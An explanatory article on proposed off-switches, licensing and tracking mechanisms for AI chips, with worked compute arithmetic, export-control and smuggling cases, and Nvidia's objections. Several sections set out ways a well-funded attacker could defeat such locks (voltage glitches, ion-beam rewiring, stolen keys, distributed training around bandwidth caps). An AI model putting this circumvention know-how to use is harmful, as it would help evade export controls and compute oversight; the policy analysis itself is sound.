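# Off-switches and tracking for AI chips: how they would work, who proposes them, and the industry case against them

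## AI chips, training runs and the idea of control through hardware

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a computer chip, its built-in software or its casing that help to enforce or check a rule about how people use the chip. Interest in them is mostly about AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Some proposals would let a government or a manufacturer disable a chip remotely. Others would limit what the chip can do or verify which country it is in. Researchers and some members of the US Congress favour versions of the idea, partly to keep American chips out of China and partly to make future rules on AI enforceable. Nvidia, the best-known designer of AI chips, and the semiconductor trade groups argue against making such features compulsory.

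### Chips, clusters and FLOP

AI chips are specialized to multiply and add large tables of numbers very fast, running thousands of operations at once. Many descend from graphics processing units, so people still call them GPUs. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *AI chips*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Analysts usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100 by converting them into "H100-equivalents".

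Training adjusts a model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that make it up. The developer feeds in a batch of text or images, measures the error in the model's predictions, adjusts each parameter to reduce that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A single chip would take too long, so developers divide the work across a cluster. Each chip takes a share of the data or holds a slice of the model. After every step, the chips exchange results so that they all continue from the same numbers, which makes the fast links between them almost as important as the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100 chips as an example of what a leading developer uses.

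The size of a training run is a count of operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and there are two common ways to estimate the total. The hardware route multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time they run. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Suppose that it achieves 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Then 100,000 of them running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform

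100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A single chip would need more than 20,000 years. The total can also be estimated from the model, since training takes about six operations per parameter in use for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model using a trillion parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens would also need about 3 × 10^26 operations. So an outsider with reliable figures for the hardware can test what a developer claims about the model.

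Lawmakers have written such totals into rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the cluster above would cross in about three days. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The computer scientist Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these schemes are weak because regulators rely on the developer's own figure. Neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical way to check that figure or detect unreported runs.

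### Why regulators look to the chips

Training data and algorithms are information that anyone with a copy can duplicate, whereas chips are physical objects. According to Ansari, this makes large-scale computing detectable, because it uses a lot of power; excludable, because a government can keep the chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, in FLOP.

The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most high-end AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC needs to do so. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule about those chips could cover nearly all of the largest training runs without affecting phones, cars or laptops.

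That concentration has limits, which restrict what a mechanism inside American chips could achieve. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a family of AI chips that Google designed, in the third quarter of 2026, so a rule that covered only Nvidia would miss many chips. China's Huawei makes its own Ascend chips, which a mechanism in American chips would not affect. Ascend chips still account for a modest share of AI computing. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre.

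### Export controls and smuggling

The United States already regulates where these chips go, but it does so through licences, and a chip works just as well without one. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. By late 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS has also loosened some rules. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began to judge them case by case, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. Chinese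 firms had also been able to rent chips in other countries, which BIS restricted in November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give such firms more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

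Many chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because public allegations account for only about 300,000, few of them proven in court, and the rest is a guess at how much smuggling never becomes public. The largest indictment concerns servers from a manufacturer that press reports identify as Super Micro Computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026) alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of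 April and May 2025 alone. One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The manufacturer's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, though he denied that Nvidia had broken the rules.

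### Firmware, signatures and nonces

Nearly every proposal to put a rule inside the chip uses the same three pieces of ordinary computer engineering.

Firmware is the software stored on a device that starts the device and controls basic functions such as speed and power use. It runs underneath the operating system. A rule in firmware is easy to add because an update can deliver it to chips that customers already own, but anyone who can replace the firmware can also remove the rule. Many chips therefore run only firmware that has the maker's digital signature.

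A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a file, a computer combines the file with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then check whether the private key produced that signature for exactly that file. If even one character of the file changes, the check fails. If the keys are long enough, no existing computer can work out the private key from the public one.

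This suits chips well because checking a signature requires no secret. A maker can store its public key in every chip it sells, and a thief who reads the key from a chip still cannot sign anything with it. He may have more success replacing the key with his own or damaging the circuit that checks signatures. A chip can also hold its own private key and use it to sign statements about its identity, its firmware or the work it did, which outsiders can check with the matching public key. Engineers call this attestation. An attacker who extracts the private key can forge any statement in that chip's name.

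A signature does not show when it was made, so a chip's owner could save last month's signed permission and reuse it indefinitely. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The chip generates a random number and sends it with its request, and the licensing office includes that number in the permission it signs. The chip accepts a permission only if it contains the number from the current request. An outsider who wants to query a chip can likewise send it a new number to sign, so nobody can have recorded the answer beforehand.

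### Halting, limiting and verifying

With these parts an engineer can build mechanisms that do three rather different jobs.

An off-switch stops a chip from working, either on command or when its permission to run expires. Expiry doesn't require anyone to contact the chip, so it can stop even a smuggled chip with no internet connection.

A mechanism that limits a chip lets it keep working but could cap its speed, the total FLOP it may perform, or the number of other chips it may connect to. O'Gara and colleagues discuss the last option. Every large training run needs chips to exchange results, so chips that can link up only in small groups would be poorly suited to training the largest new models, though they would still run finished ones. A cap on total FLOP also works as a halting mechanism, because the chip stops once it reaches the cap.

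Verification does not restrict the chip. It gives an outsider evidence of where the chip is or what it computed, and leaves the response to people. The Super Micro case shows the need for it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. A sticker can pass from one box to another. An empty replica cannot sign a fresh nonce with a private key that sits inside a chip in China. (A signed reply shows only that the real chip exists and is running; establishing where it is takes more work.)

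A designer can also combine location tracking with an off-switch. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let someone deactivate chips that turn up in countries under export controls.

### Four hard cases

An off-switch, or kill switch, is a mechanism that stops a chip from working. A backdoor is a way into a device that its owner does not know about or has not agreed to. Critics of hardware controls often use the two terms interchangeably, but a feature can be one without being the other.

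If a chipmaker builds in a secret command that disables its chips, the command is both an off-switch and a backdoor. It is a backdoor even if the maker never sends it, because customers don't know that the maker can shut down their machines. Telling them would not remove all of the danger, since anyone who stole the maker's private key could also send the command.

A chip that stops working when its licence lapses, as its manual and sales contract both explain, has an off-switch but no backdoor. Whether buyers have "agreed to" the mechanism is arguable if the law requires every American maker to sell such chips, since buyers would know about it but could hardly refuse it. Disclosing the mechanism also doesn't make its code free of flaws. Nvidia objects to kill switches largely on the grounds that they create security holes. That objection applies to disclosed mechanisms as well as hidden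 ones, so replying "it isn't a backdoor" doesn't answer it.

Software that reports a chip's location but cannot stop anything is not an off-switch, and it is a backdoor only if the maker conceals it from the owner. Nvidia has a product in this area, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang presented to the senators as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The distinction matters in Congress, where the Chip Security Act, a bill largely about location verification, was still pending in December 2026. A requirement to report location becomes part of an off-switch only if somebody adds a mechanism that acts on the report.

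A remote lock that the owner can turn off is an off-switch by the definition above, since a command stops the device, but it is plainly not a backdoor. Many phones have a similar lock for use after a theft. Such a lock protects the owner against other people, whereas export controls often have to work against the owner. For example, the company that prosecutors say passed $2.5 billion of servers through Southeast Asia had bought them from the manufacturer in the normal way. It would have controlled any such lock and could have turned it off before the servers left for China.

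## Licences that a chip must renew to keep working

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds an unexpired licence, a small file signed by a regulator. The owner must keep obtaining new licences and cannot turn the requirement off. The scheme is called "offline" because the file can be delivered on a memory stick, so the chip never needs an internet connection. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) were among the first to propose it for AI chips, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. These licences are separate from the export licences that BIS grants to sellers.

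### From request to refusal

The clearest account of the cycle comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He describes it for circuits built into the chip, but firmware could follow the same steps:

1. The chip starts up with an allowance of zero. It generates a nonce and sends it out.
2. The regulator decides whether this owner may go on using the chip. If so, it signs a licence that contains the nonce and returns it.
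3. The chip checks the signature and the nonce.
4. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each unit of work reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until another licence arrives.

The owner's computers would probably carry these messages. This poses little risk because the chip would reject an altered or reused licence. With 128-bit random numbers, Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches one from any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10^-25. Each number takes up 16 bytes, so one request from each of 100,000 chips would total 1.6 megabytes. A site that keeps its machines off the internet for security could therefore bring in its licences on a physical drive, an option that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions.

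*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because the chip stops working if its owner blocks the renewal. Engineers call this arrangement a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. A stop command is less reliable because the owner controls every cable that enters the machine and can filter the command out. The command also cannot reach a chip kept in a shielded room with no network connection, possibly in a country nobody has identified.

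Withholding a licence is useful only if the regulator knows when to do it. A company that buys servers under false pretences can apply for licences under the same pretences and forward them to wherever the servers went. The five steps do not reveal where the chip is. A regulator could make each renewal depend on a report of the chip's location or activity, but the scheme would then depend on the report being accurate.

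Licensing has an advantage over limits on how many chips can connect. Developers may learn to train large models across distant sites with slow links between them, which would weaken those limits. A licence applies to each chip separately, so developers can't avoid it by splitting up a cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Baker et al., 2026) lists licensing among the countermeasures to such training, and O'Gara and colleagues also expect it to hold up better than limits on clusters.

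The regulator also has to choose what counts as use. O'Gara and colleagues list several candidates from the RAND report, including running time, energy, multiplications and data moved to memory. Metering traffic between chips would mainly limit work that needs many chips, such as large training runs, while metering energy would limit any work the chip did.

### A firmware version for chips already sold

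New circuits take years to design, and chips that contain them take even longer to replace those already in use. In an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie looked for the simplest licensing scheme that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update.

Petrie's licence is a file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. Clock cycles are the ticks that pace everything a chip does. His example grants 10^15 of them, which would last a little over six days at 1.8 billion a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Cycles pass whether the chip is multiplying or waiting for data, so the licence in effect limits running time. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he only wanted to turn chips on and off, without judging what they were doing.

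In the main version of this design, the chip remembers the serial number of the last licence it used and rejects any licence whose number isn't higher. Because this version doesn't use a nonce, an owner can store several licences in advance and avoid interruptions. The design needs three hardware features.

Firmware verification means the chip runs only firmware signed by its maker. Without it, an owner could load firmware that never checks for a licence.

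Rollback protection stops a chip from running the maker's older firmware, which has a genuine signature but no licence check. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and it won't start any firmware below that version. An owner has to raise the number when installing the update, and Petrie wants the chip to prove by attestation that it has been raised.

Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents when the power is off and resists rewriting by the owner. It holds the chip's identity and the record of used licences. If the owner could restore last week's contents, last week's licence would work again.

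The memory limits how often a chip can renew its licence. Petrie suggests using the same sort of one-way memory that protects the firmware version, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used up one bit, one-day licences over five years would need 1,825 bits. A chip with only 100 to spare would need licences that lasted about 18 days on average. Designers could instead go back to nonces, which need no record of past licences but require the chip to request a new licence every time it starts.

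Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment within 12 months was possible in the best case. He compared this to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its graphics cards in 2021, and thought licensing was probably simpler because the chip doesn't have to recognise what kind of work it is doing. He made these estimates as an outsider, and says that the chip details on which the work depends are not public. Those 12 months have long passed, and Ansari's survey of April 2026 still lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that need research. It also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip controls. This doesn't prove Petrie's estimate wrong, because only a chipmaker could carry out the plan and Nvidia opposes kill switches.

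The update also has to be installed on the chips. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. This might work on a large American cloud company, but it wouldn't work on the owners of chips already smuggled into China, who have no reason to install the update.

Petrie acknowledges the other weaknesses. A firmware scheme on existing hardware remains exposed to physical attacks, which might interfere with the meter, the allowance check or the mechanism that halts the chip. Owners might also hoard licences. A thief who obtained the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and a stolen firmware key or a dishonest employee at the chipmaker could also defeat the scheme. A single flawed firmware release would stay usable on any chip that had not yet moved to a later version.

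His defence is that an attack requiring expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip may succeed in a laboratory and still be impractical for someone with thousands of chips to unlock. This is reasonable for physical attacks but unconvincing for software flaws, since a working exploit is very easy to copy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for licensing as part of a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, rates the firmware version easy to introduce but low in resistance to tampering. It repeats Petrie's estimate that this version could be ready within a year. Petrie's later design would put thousands of separate licence checks into the circuits of each chip.

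### What the H100 already has

According to Nvidia's product brief for one model of the H100, which Petrie quotes, a separate security device authenticates the firmware before the chip can start from it and provides rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 must have secure memory, because the minimum firmware version number has to be stored somewhere. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show how much of that memory is free.

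The H100 can also measure its own use. According to Ansari, the RAND report found that the chip has counters for FLOP, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, but that a designer would need to add logic to enforce a limit. Nvidia included the counters to help engineers find faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest way to meter a chip and the weakest against a hostile owner.

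So the H100 seems to have most of the parts needed for licensing, but nobody has shown publicly that together they make a system that an owner cannot defeat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that licences on current chips "may be possible" through firmware updates, but notes in its discussion of location checks that current chips may not protect their private keys against physical attack. A chip needs such a key to prove that it has installed the update, though not to check a licence.

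### Slowing down instead of stopping

In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, an unlicensed chip keeps running at 1 percent of its computing performance. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000, and a training run with 100 days left would take another 27 years. The remaining performance might help an honest operator, who could still start the machines, copy saved work off them and find out why the licence hadn't arrived. It would also help a dishonest operator with enough chips, since the estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China would still do the work of 6,600 H100s.

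Other versions restrict only some functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes devices that might need a licence only for particular actions, such as a specific training run, although a stricter setting would require one for any use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips would periodically send in certificates of the work they had done, and would lose some functions if no confirmation came back in time.

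RAND compared its scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product for Intel's Xeon server processors. Intel shipped processors with certain features locked, and customers bought licences to unlock them. Intel's documentation also describes an attestation service that authenticates the hardware and checks measurements of its firmware.

The precedent is much less informative about security. A customer who didn't buy Intel's licence still had a working processor, and cheating could save them only the price of the extra features. Intel could also tolerate a few cheats. An AI chip that drops to 1 percent is nearly worthless, so its owner would have a far stronger motive to break the lock, and might have help from a government's laboratories.

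### One day or thirty

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much use each licence should allow. An example shows what depends on it. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieving 40 percent of that. In a day, one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP,

and the whole cluster 3.5 × 10^24. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days. Now suppose that the regulator refuses all further licences. The chips carry on until their allowance is gone, so the length of the licence sets the most that they can still do.

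| Licence length | Most the cluster can do after a refusal | Share of the run | Licences for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.7% | 14.5 million |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 5% | 2.1 million |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 21% | 500,000 |

With thirty-day licences, the computing done after a refusal to renew could alone be ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A refusal in the last month of a training run would not stop the developer from finishing the model if the chips had renewed shortly before.

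These are upper limits. If the regulator refused renewal at a random moment, on average half the allowance would already be used. But the limits assume that the regulator acts at once. If it needs three weeks to notice a problem and decide how to respond, the run continues for up to 22 days with one-day licences and up to 51 days with thirty-day ones. The limits also assume that the owner has no spare licences. To prevent hoarding, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof from each chip that it has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

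A lawful user has good reasons to want the longer licence. If the connection to the regulator fails, a one-day licence leaves at most 24 hours to repair it before the cluster stops. Hourly top-ups would keep the reserve close to a full day, but chips that wait until their allowance is nearly gone before requesting more would leave less time. If the chips cost $30,000 each and last five years, every idle day wastes about $1.6 million of their purchase price, before counting staff and buildings. The developer wouldn't lose the whole run, since training software regularly saves its progress. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Thirty-day licences would allow most of a month for repairs, which matters even more if the fault is at the regulator and affects every data centre at once.

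Shorter licences need more renewals, which creates more chances for one to fail. If one renewal in a million fails, the 145-day run would have 14 or 15 failures with one-day licences and perhaps one failure in every two runs with thirty-day licences. Because the chips exchange results after every step, a single stopped chip can hold up the rest until the operator replaces it or works around it.

A longer licence gives no protection against a power cut, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off. If a storm cut off the power and the network together, a data centre on thirty-day licences would restart with no allowance, just like one on daily licences. The firmware design lets an owner store unused licences for such an emergency, but an owner who has stored a month of licences can also ignore a refusal to issue more for a month.

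## Off-switches and speed limits built into the chip's circuits

Firmware checks the licence in only one place, so anyone who bypasses that check can use the whole chip. In September 2025 Petrie published a design that moves the check into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Other researchers have worked on milder limits, which leave a chip running but restrict how many other chips it can work with or how fast it can run an AI model.

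### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie calls each copy of the lock a security block. It contains a random-number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, a counter for the allowance and a small piece of the chip's ordinary circuitry, such as a part that adds numbers or directs data around the chip. The simplest example in the paper is a switch that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. When the allowance runs out, the switch stops working and data no longer reaches its destination.

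Each block starts from zero, goes through the licence cycle separately and needs its own signed licence. A few unlicensed blocks can corrupt a calculation by skipping some additions or sending some data to the wrong place, so the owner needs valid licences for nearly all of them.

A small processor on the chip would collect the nonces, send them out and pass the returning licences to the right blocks. Nvidia's chips already contain processors that could do this. The processor would need no special protection, because every block would check its own licence. The regulator's public key would be built into the chip's wiring at the factory, so an attacker could not substitute his own key by changing a file.

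Defending a computer is usually harder than attacking it, since the defender has to fix every vulnerability and the attacker needs only one. Petrie argues that security blocks reverse this, because an attacker who defeats one block still has thousands left to unlock. Suppose a technique unlocks a block without damaging it 99.9 percent of the time. It almost always works on a chip with a single block. With 1,000 blocks, it unlocks the whole chip 37 percent of the time, and with 10,000 blocks, about once in 22,000 attempts.

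This calculation assumes that the attacker needs every block unlocked. The paper says so in one place, but elsewhere it says the attacker needs to disable "the majority". The number needed depends on how many faults a chip can work around. Manufacturers already sell chips with a few defective cores switched off, so an attacker could probably leave some blocks locked.

It also assumes that the blocks fail independently, which is harder to defend because all ten thousand are identical and share any design flaw. If an error made the signature checker accept a forged licence, the same method of forgery would unlock every block on every chip.

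Redundancy can also hurt an honest owner. If one block in a million is faulty and stays locked, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks will have a part that never works. Petrie expects the methods engineers use to test other chip components to keep this risk down. A manufacturer could also build in a way to bypass faulty blocks, but an attacker would then try to use it on working blocks.

### Half a percent of the chip

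The signature checker takes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks the total is

40,000 × 10,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors.

An H100 has 80 billion, or 8 × 10^10, so the blocks would add about 0.5 percent.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. He infers from experience with smartcards and payment terminals that protection against physical attack needs a good deal of extra circuitry, such as glitch detectors, random masking, and circuits that always take the same time to finish. Masking and constant timing mainly protect secrets from someone who measures the chip's power use, and the main version of the block holds no secret. It would still need glitch detectors, and Petrie's rounding leaves only 4,000 transistors for everything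 other than the signature checker. But even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would add only 2.5 percent to the chip's transistor count, and 1,000 blocks would add 0.25 percent.

Placing the blocks may be a bigger problem than their size. Engineers arrange a chip's circuits so that signals arrive within tiny fractions of a second, and Petrie suggests putting blocks where there is time to spare. He also wants an audit to confirm that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks. Some of those paths will have no time to spare, and only a chip designer could say how the extra delay would affect the chip.

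The blocks also increase the amount of data sent to the regulator. With 10,000 blocks on every chip, the nonces from 100,000 chips grow from 1.6 megabytes to 16 gigabytes, and the regulator has to sign a billion licences for each renewal. The files would still fit on a memory stick, but the owner of a data centre kept off the internet might worry more about what they contain, since nobody can tell a random number from an encrypted message by looking at it. Petrie concedes that even 10 kilobytes from each chip may raise fears of leaked data.

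One figure in the paper is wrong: the 36 trillion earlier licences behind Petrie's estimate of the chance of a repeated nonce. He assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day for five years, which comes to only a tenth of that:

10^3 × 10^6 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10^12.

The paper's total would be right if each chip had 10,000 blocks. Using the corrected total lowers the chance of a match from about 10^-25 to about 10^-26. Both are negligible, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion.

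### Two kinds of attacker

Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that unlocks one chip after months of work has not defeated the scheme. The main adversary he considers is a secret private project with about $1 billion and skilled hardware engineers. A state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession is harder to stop. It may have helped to design or manufacture them, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

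If a project with a budget of $1 billion buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, it has $700 million left, or $70,000 per chip, to spend on unlocking them. The defence therefore has to make unlocking slow and unreliable as well as expensive.

An attacker could try to reuse an old licence, but the nonce prevents this. He could also write software that uses only parts of the chip that no block controls, so the layout needs an audit. Or he could try to make a block skip its check by briefly changing the voltage or firing a laser pulse at the chip. Such glitches often fail even against a single circuit. Petrie would make them harder by having blocks run their checks at random times and adding detectors that reset the allowance.

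A well-equipped attacker could use a focused beam of ions to cut or rewire the circuits, but most common tools of this kind can't resolve the smallest parts of the newest chips. Petrie also recommends placing the lock's transistors right beside the logic they control, so that a slightly misplaced cut breaks both.

Ansari agrees that physical editing does not scale, even for a state. He is more worried that a state could insert a hidden change at the design office or the factory, which would then appear in every chip of a production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. Ansari also points out that blocks spread across a chip have no single protective casing. Putting one guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would solve that problem but bring back the single point of failure. Adding more blocks also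 does not help if someone steals or destroys the regulator's keys.

### Blocks that share fewer weaknesses

Petrie proposes mixing blocks that depend on different things, so that one flaw can't unlock the whole chip. The simplest variation is to use several signature algorithms, including some that quantum computers are not expected to break. Other blocks would omit a major part of the main design.

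A block without a random-number generator could form its nonce from a permanent identity and a count of the licences it has used. It would record each licence by permanently setting one bit of memory. Petrie allows 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. But setting a bit takes a higher voltage from elsewhere on the chip, and an attacker might disable that supply to stop the count from rising.

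Another kind of block avoids public-key cryptography, in case a future quantum computer can work out the regulator's private key. The regulator and the block would instead share a secret key and use AES, a standard encryption method. An attacker could extract keys stored on the chip, so each block should have a different one. Petrie says that tens of thousands of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the chip. He bases this on a circuit that he lists as 20 square micrometres in an older 40-nanometre process. That area fits only about a hundred transistors, far too few for AES, so the unit is probably wrong.

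In the last design, which uses no cryptography, each block stores 10,000 secret random bits and the regulator keeps a copy. To renew, the block picks 50 positions at random, and the licence must contain the bits at those positions. Each licence reveals some of the secret bits, so Petrie would issue these licences monthly. Allowing for restarts, he assumes 100 licences in five years, which reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the total. An eavesdropper would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take 388 days at one guess per second.

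That estimate is too generous, because an attacker who can get a different request by restarting the block could keep restarting it until he gets one in which he already knows most of the bits. The block would have to limit new requests as well as guesses.

### How long new chips would take

Nobody has made a chip with these blocks. Ansari rates embedded off-switches as plausible but in need of research. He repeats an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the start of 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that building a comparable set of controls directly into AI chips would take three to five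 years.

Older chips would fairly quickly become a small part of total computing power. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the computing power of all Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older ones would provide less than 4 percent of the total after four years. But a developer with 100,000 of today's H100s could still do the same 90-day training run, and anyone who wanted to avoid the off-switch would have a reason to buy old chips.

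The blocks also have to go inside circuits that only the chip's designer can change. Petrie says this would take substantial work by the leading designers, and Nvidia opposes kill switches. A government could order designers to do the work, but it would have to allow for the delay. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy memo, recommends that BIS stage its deadlines so that companies first introduce features that current chips can support and have longer for those that need years of research.

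The new chips could arrive too late. Ansari notes that these timescales are about as long as chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for such rules to work. If Chinese factories catch up in the meantime, an American off-switch will cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

### The Fixed Set

RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms also proposed a limit called the Fixed Set. A chip could exchange data at full speed with a small group of approved chips, known as a pod, and only slowly with any others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 128 chips as an example of a pod's size. It also describes enforcing such a limit with a secure processor beside each chip, which would encrypt the chip's traffic and so control which other chips it can work with.

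A pod can run finished models and train small ones. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a pod of 128 H100s needs about six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it sooner requires combining pods, which have to exchange results through the slow links.

How much that would slow a large run depends on the limit. Ansari mentions a proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, to allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod. Consider again the training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with 100,000 chips, a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. Suppose each pod can hold a full copy of the model and each step uses 50 million tokens. The run then has a million steps and must complete one every 7.8 seconds to finish in 90 days. After each step, the pods combine their corrections to the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the corrections take up 2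 terabytes, and with the usual method each pod sends about twice that, or 4 terabytes.

If the whole pod shares a link of 1 gigabyte per second, sending 4 terabytes takes 67 minutes, and a million steps take 127 years. If each of the 128 chips has its own gigabyte per second, the same exchange takes 31 seconds, and the run takes about a year. A rule that didn't specify whether the limit applied to the pod or to each chip could therefore make the run impossible in practice or only cause an expensive delay.

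Developers can also reduce the traffic. Some training methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before they compare results. INTELLECT-1, a model that its developers trained in this way, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. He also quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues, who cite research in which large-scale training used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. With that saving, the example looks quite different:

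| The 1 GB/s limit applies to | Time with the usual method | Time with 1% of the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pod | 127 years | 15 months |
| Each chip in the pod | 1 year | 90 days, the same as without a limit |

These times count only communication, except for the 90 days, and they assume that the saving would carry over to the largest models, which it may not. Startups have trained models across continents with up to 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size in this example, and Ansari reports that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the leading developers. Still, Al Ramiah and colleagues expect only modest benefits from the Fixed Set in the near term and think that better distributed training could quickly erode them.

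A regulator could respond by lowering the limit, but this would hurt more of the people it did not intend to restrict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a strict limit might allow pods to serve text models but not models that handle images or video, which move far more data. Scientists who run large simulations also need fast links between many chips. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent the largest training runs and still permit that kind of work.

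A version of the Fixed Set could work with existing chips, which gives it a practical advantage over an off-switch. Operators could install networking equipment that restricts traffic between pods, and inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing anyone's code. Ansari rates such external limits on cluster size as achievable in the near term but calls restrictions inside the chip speculative.

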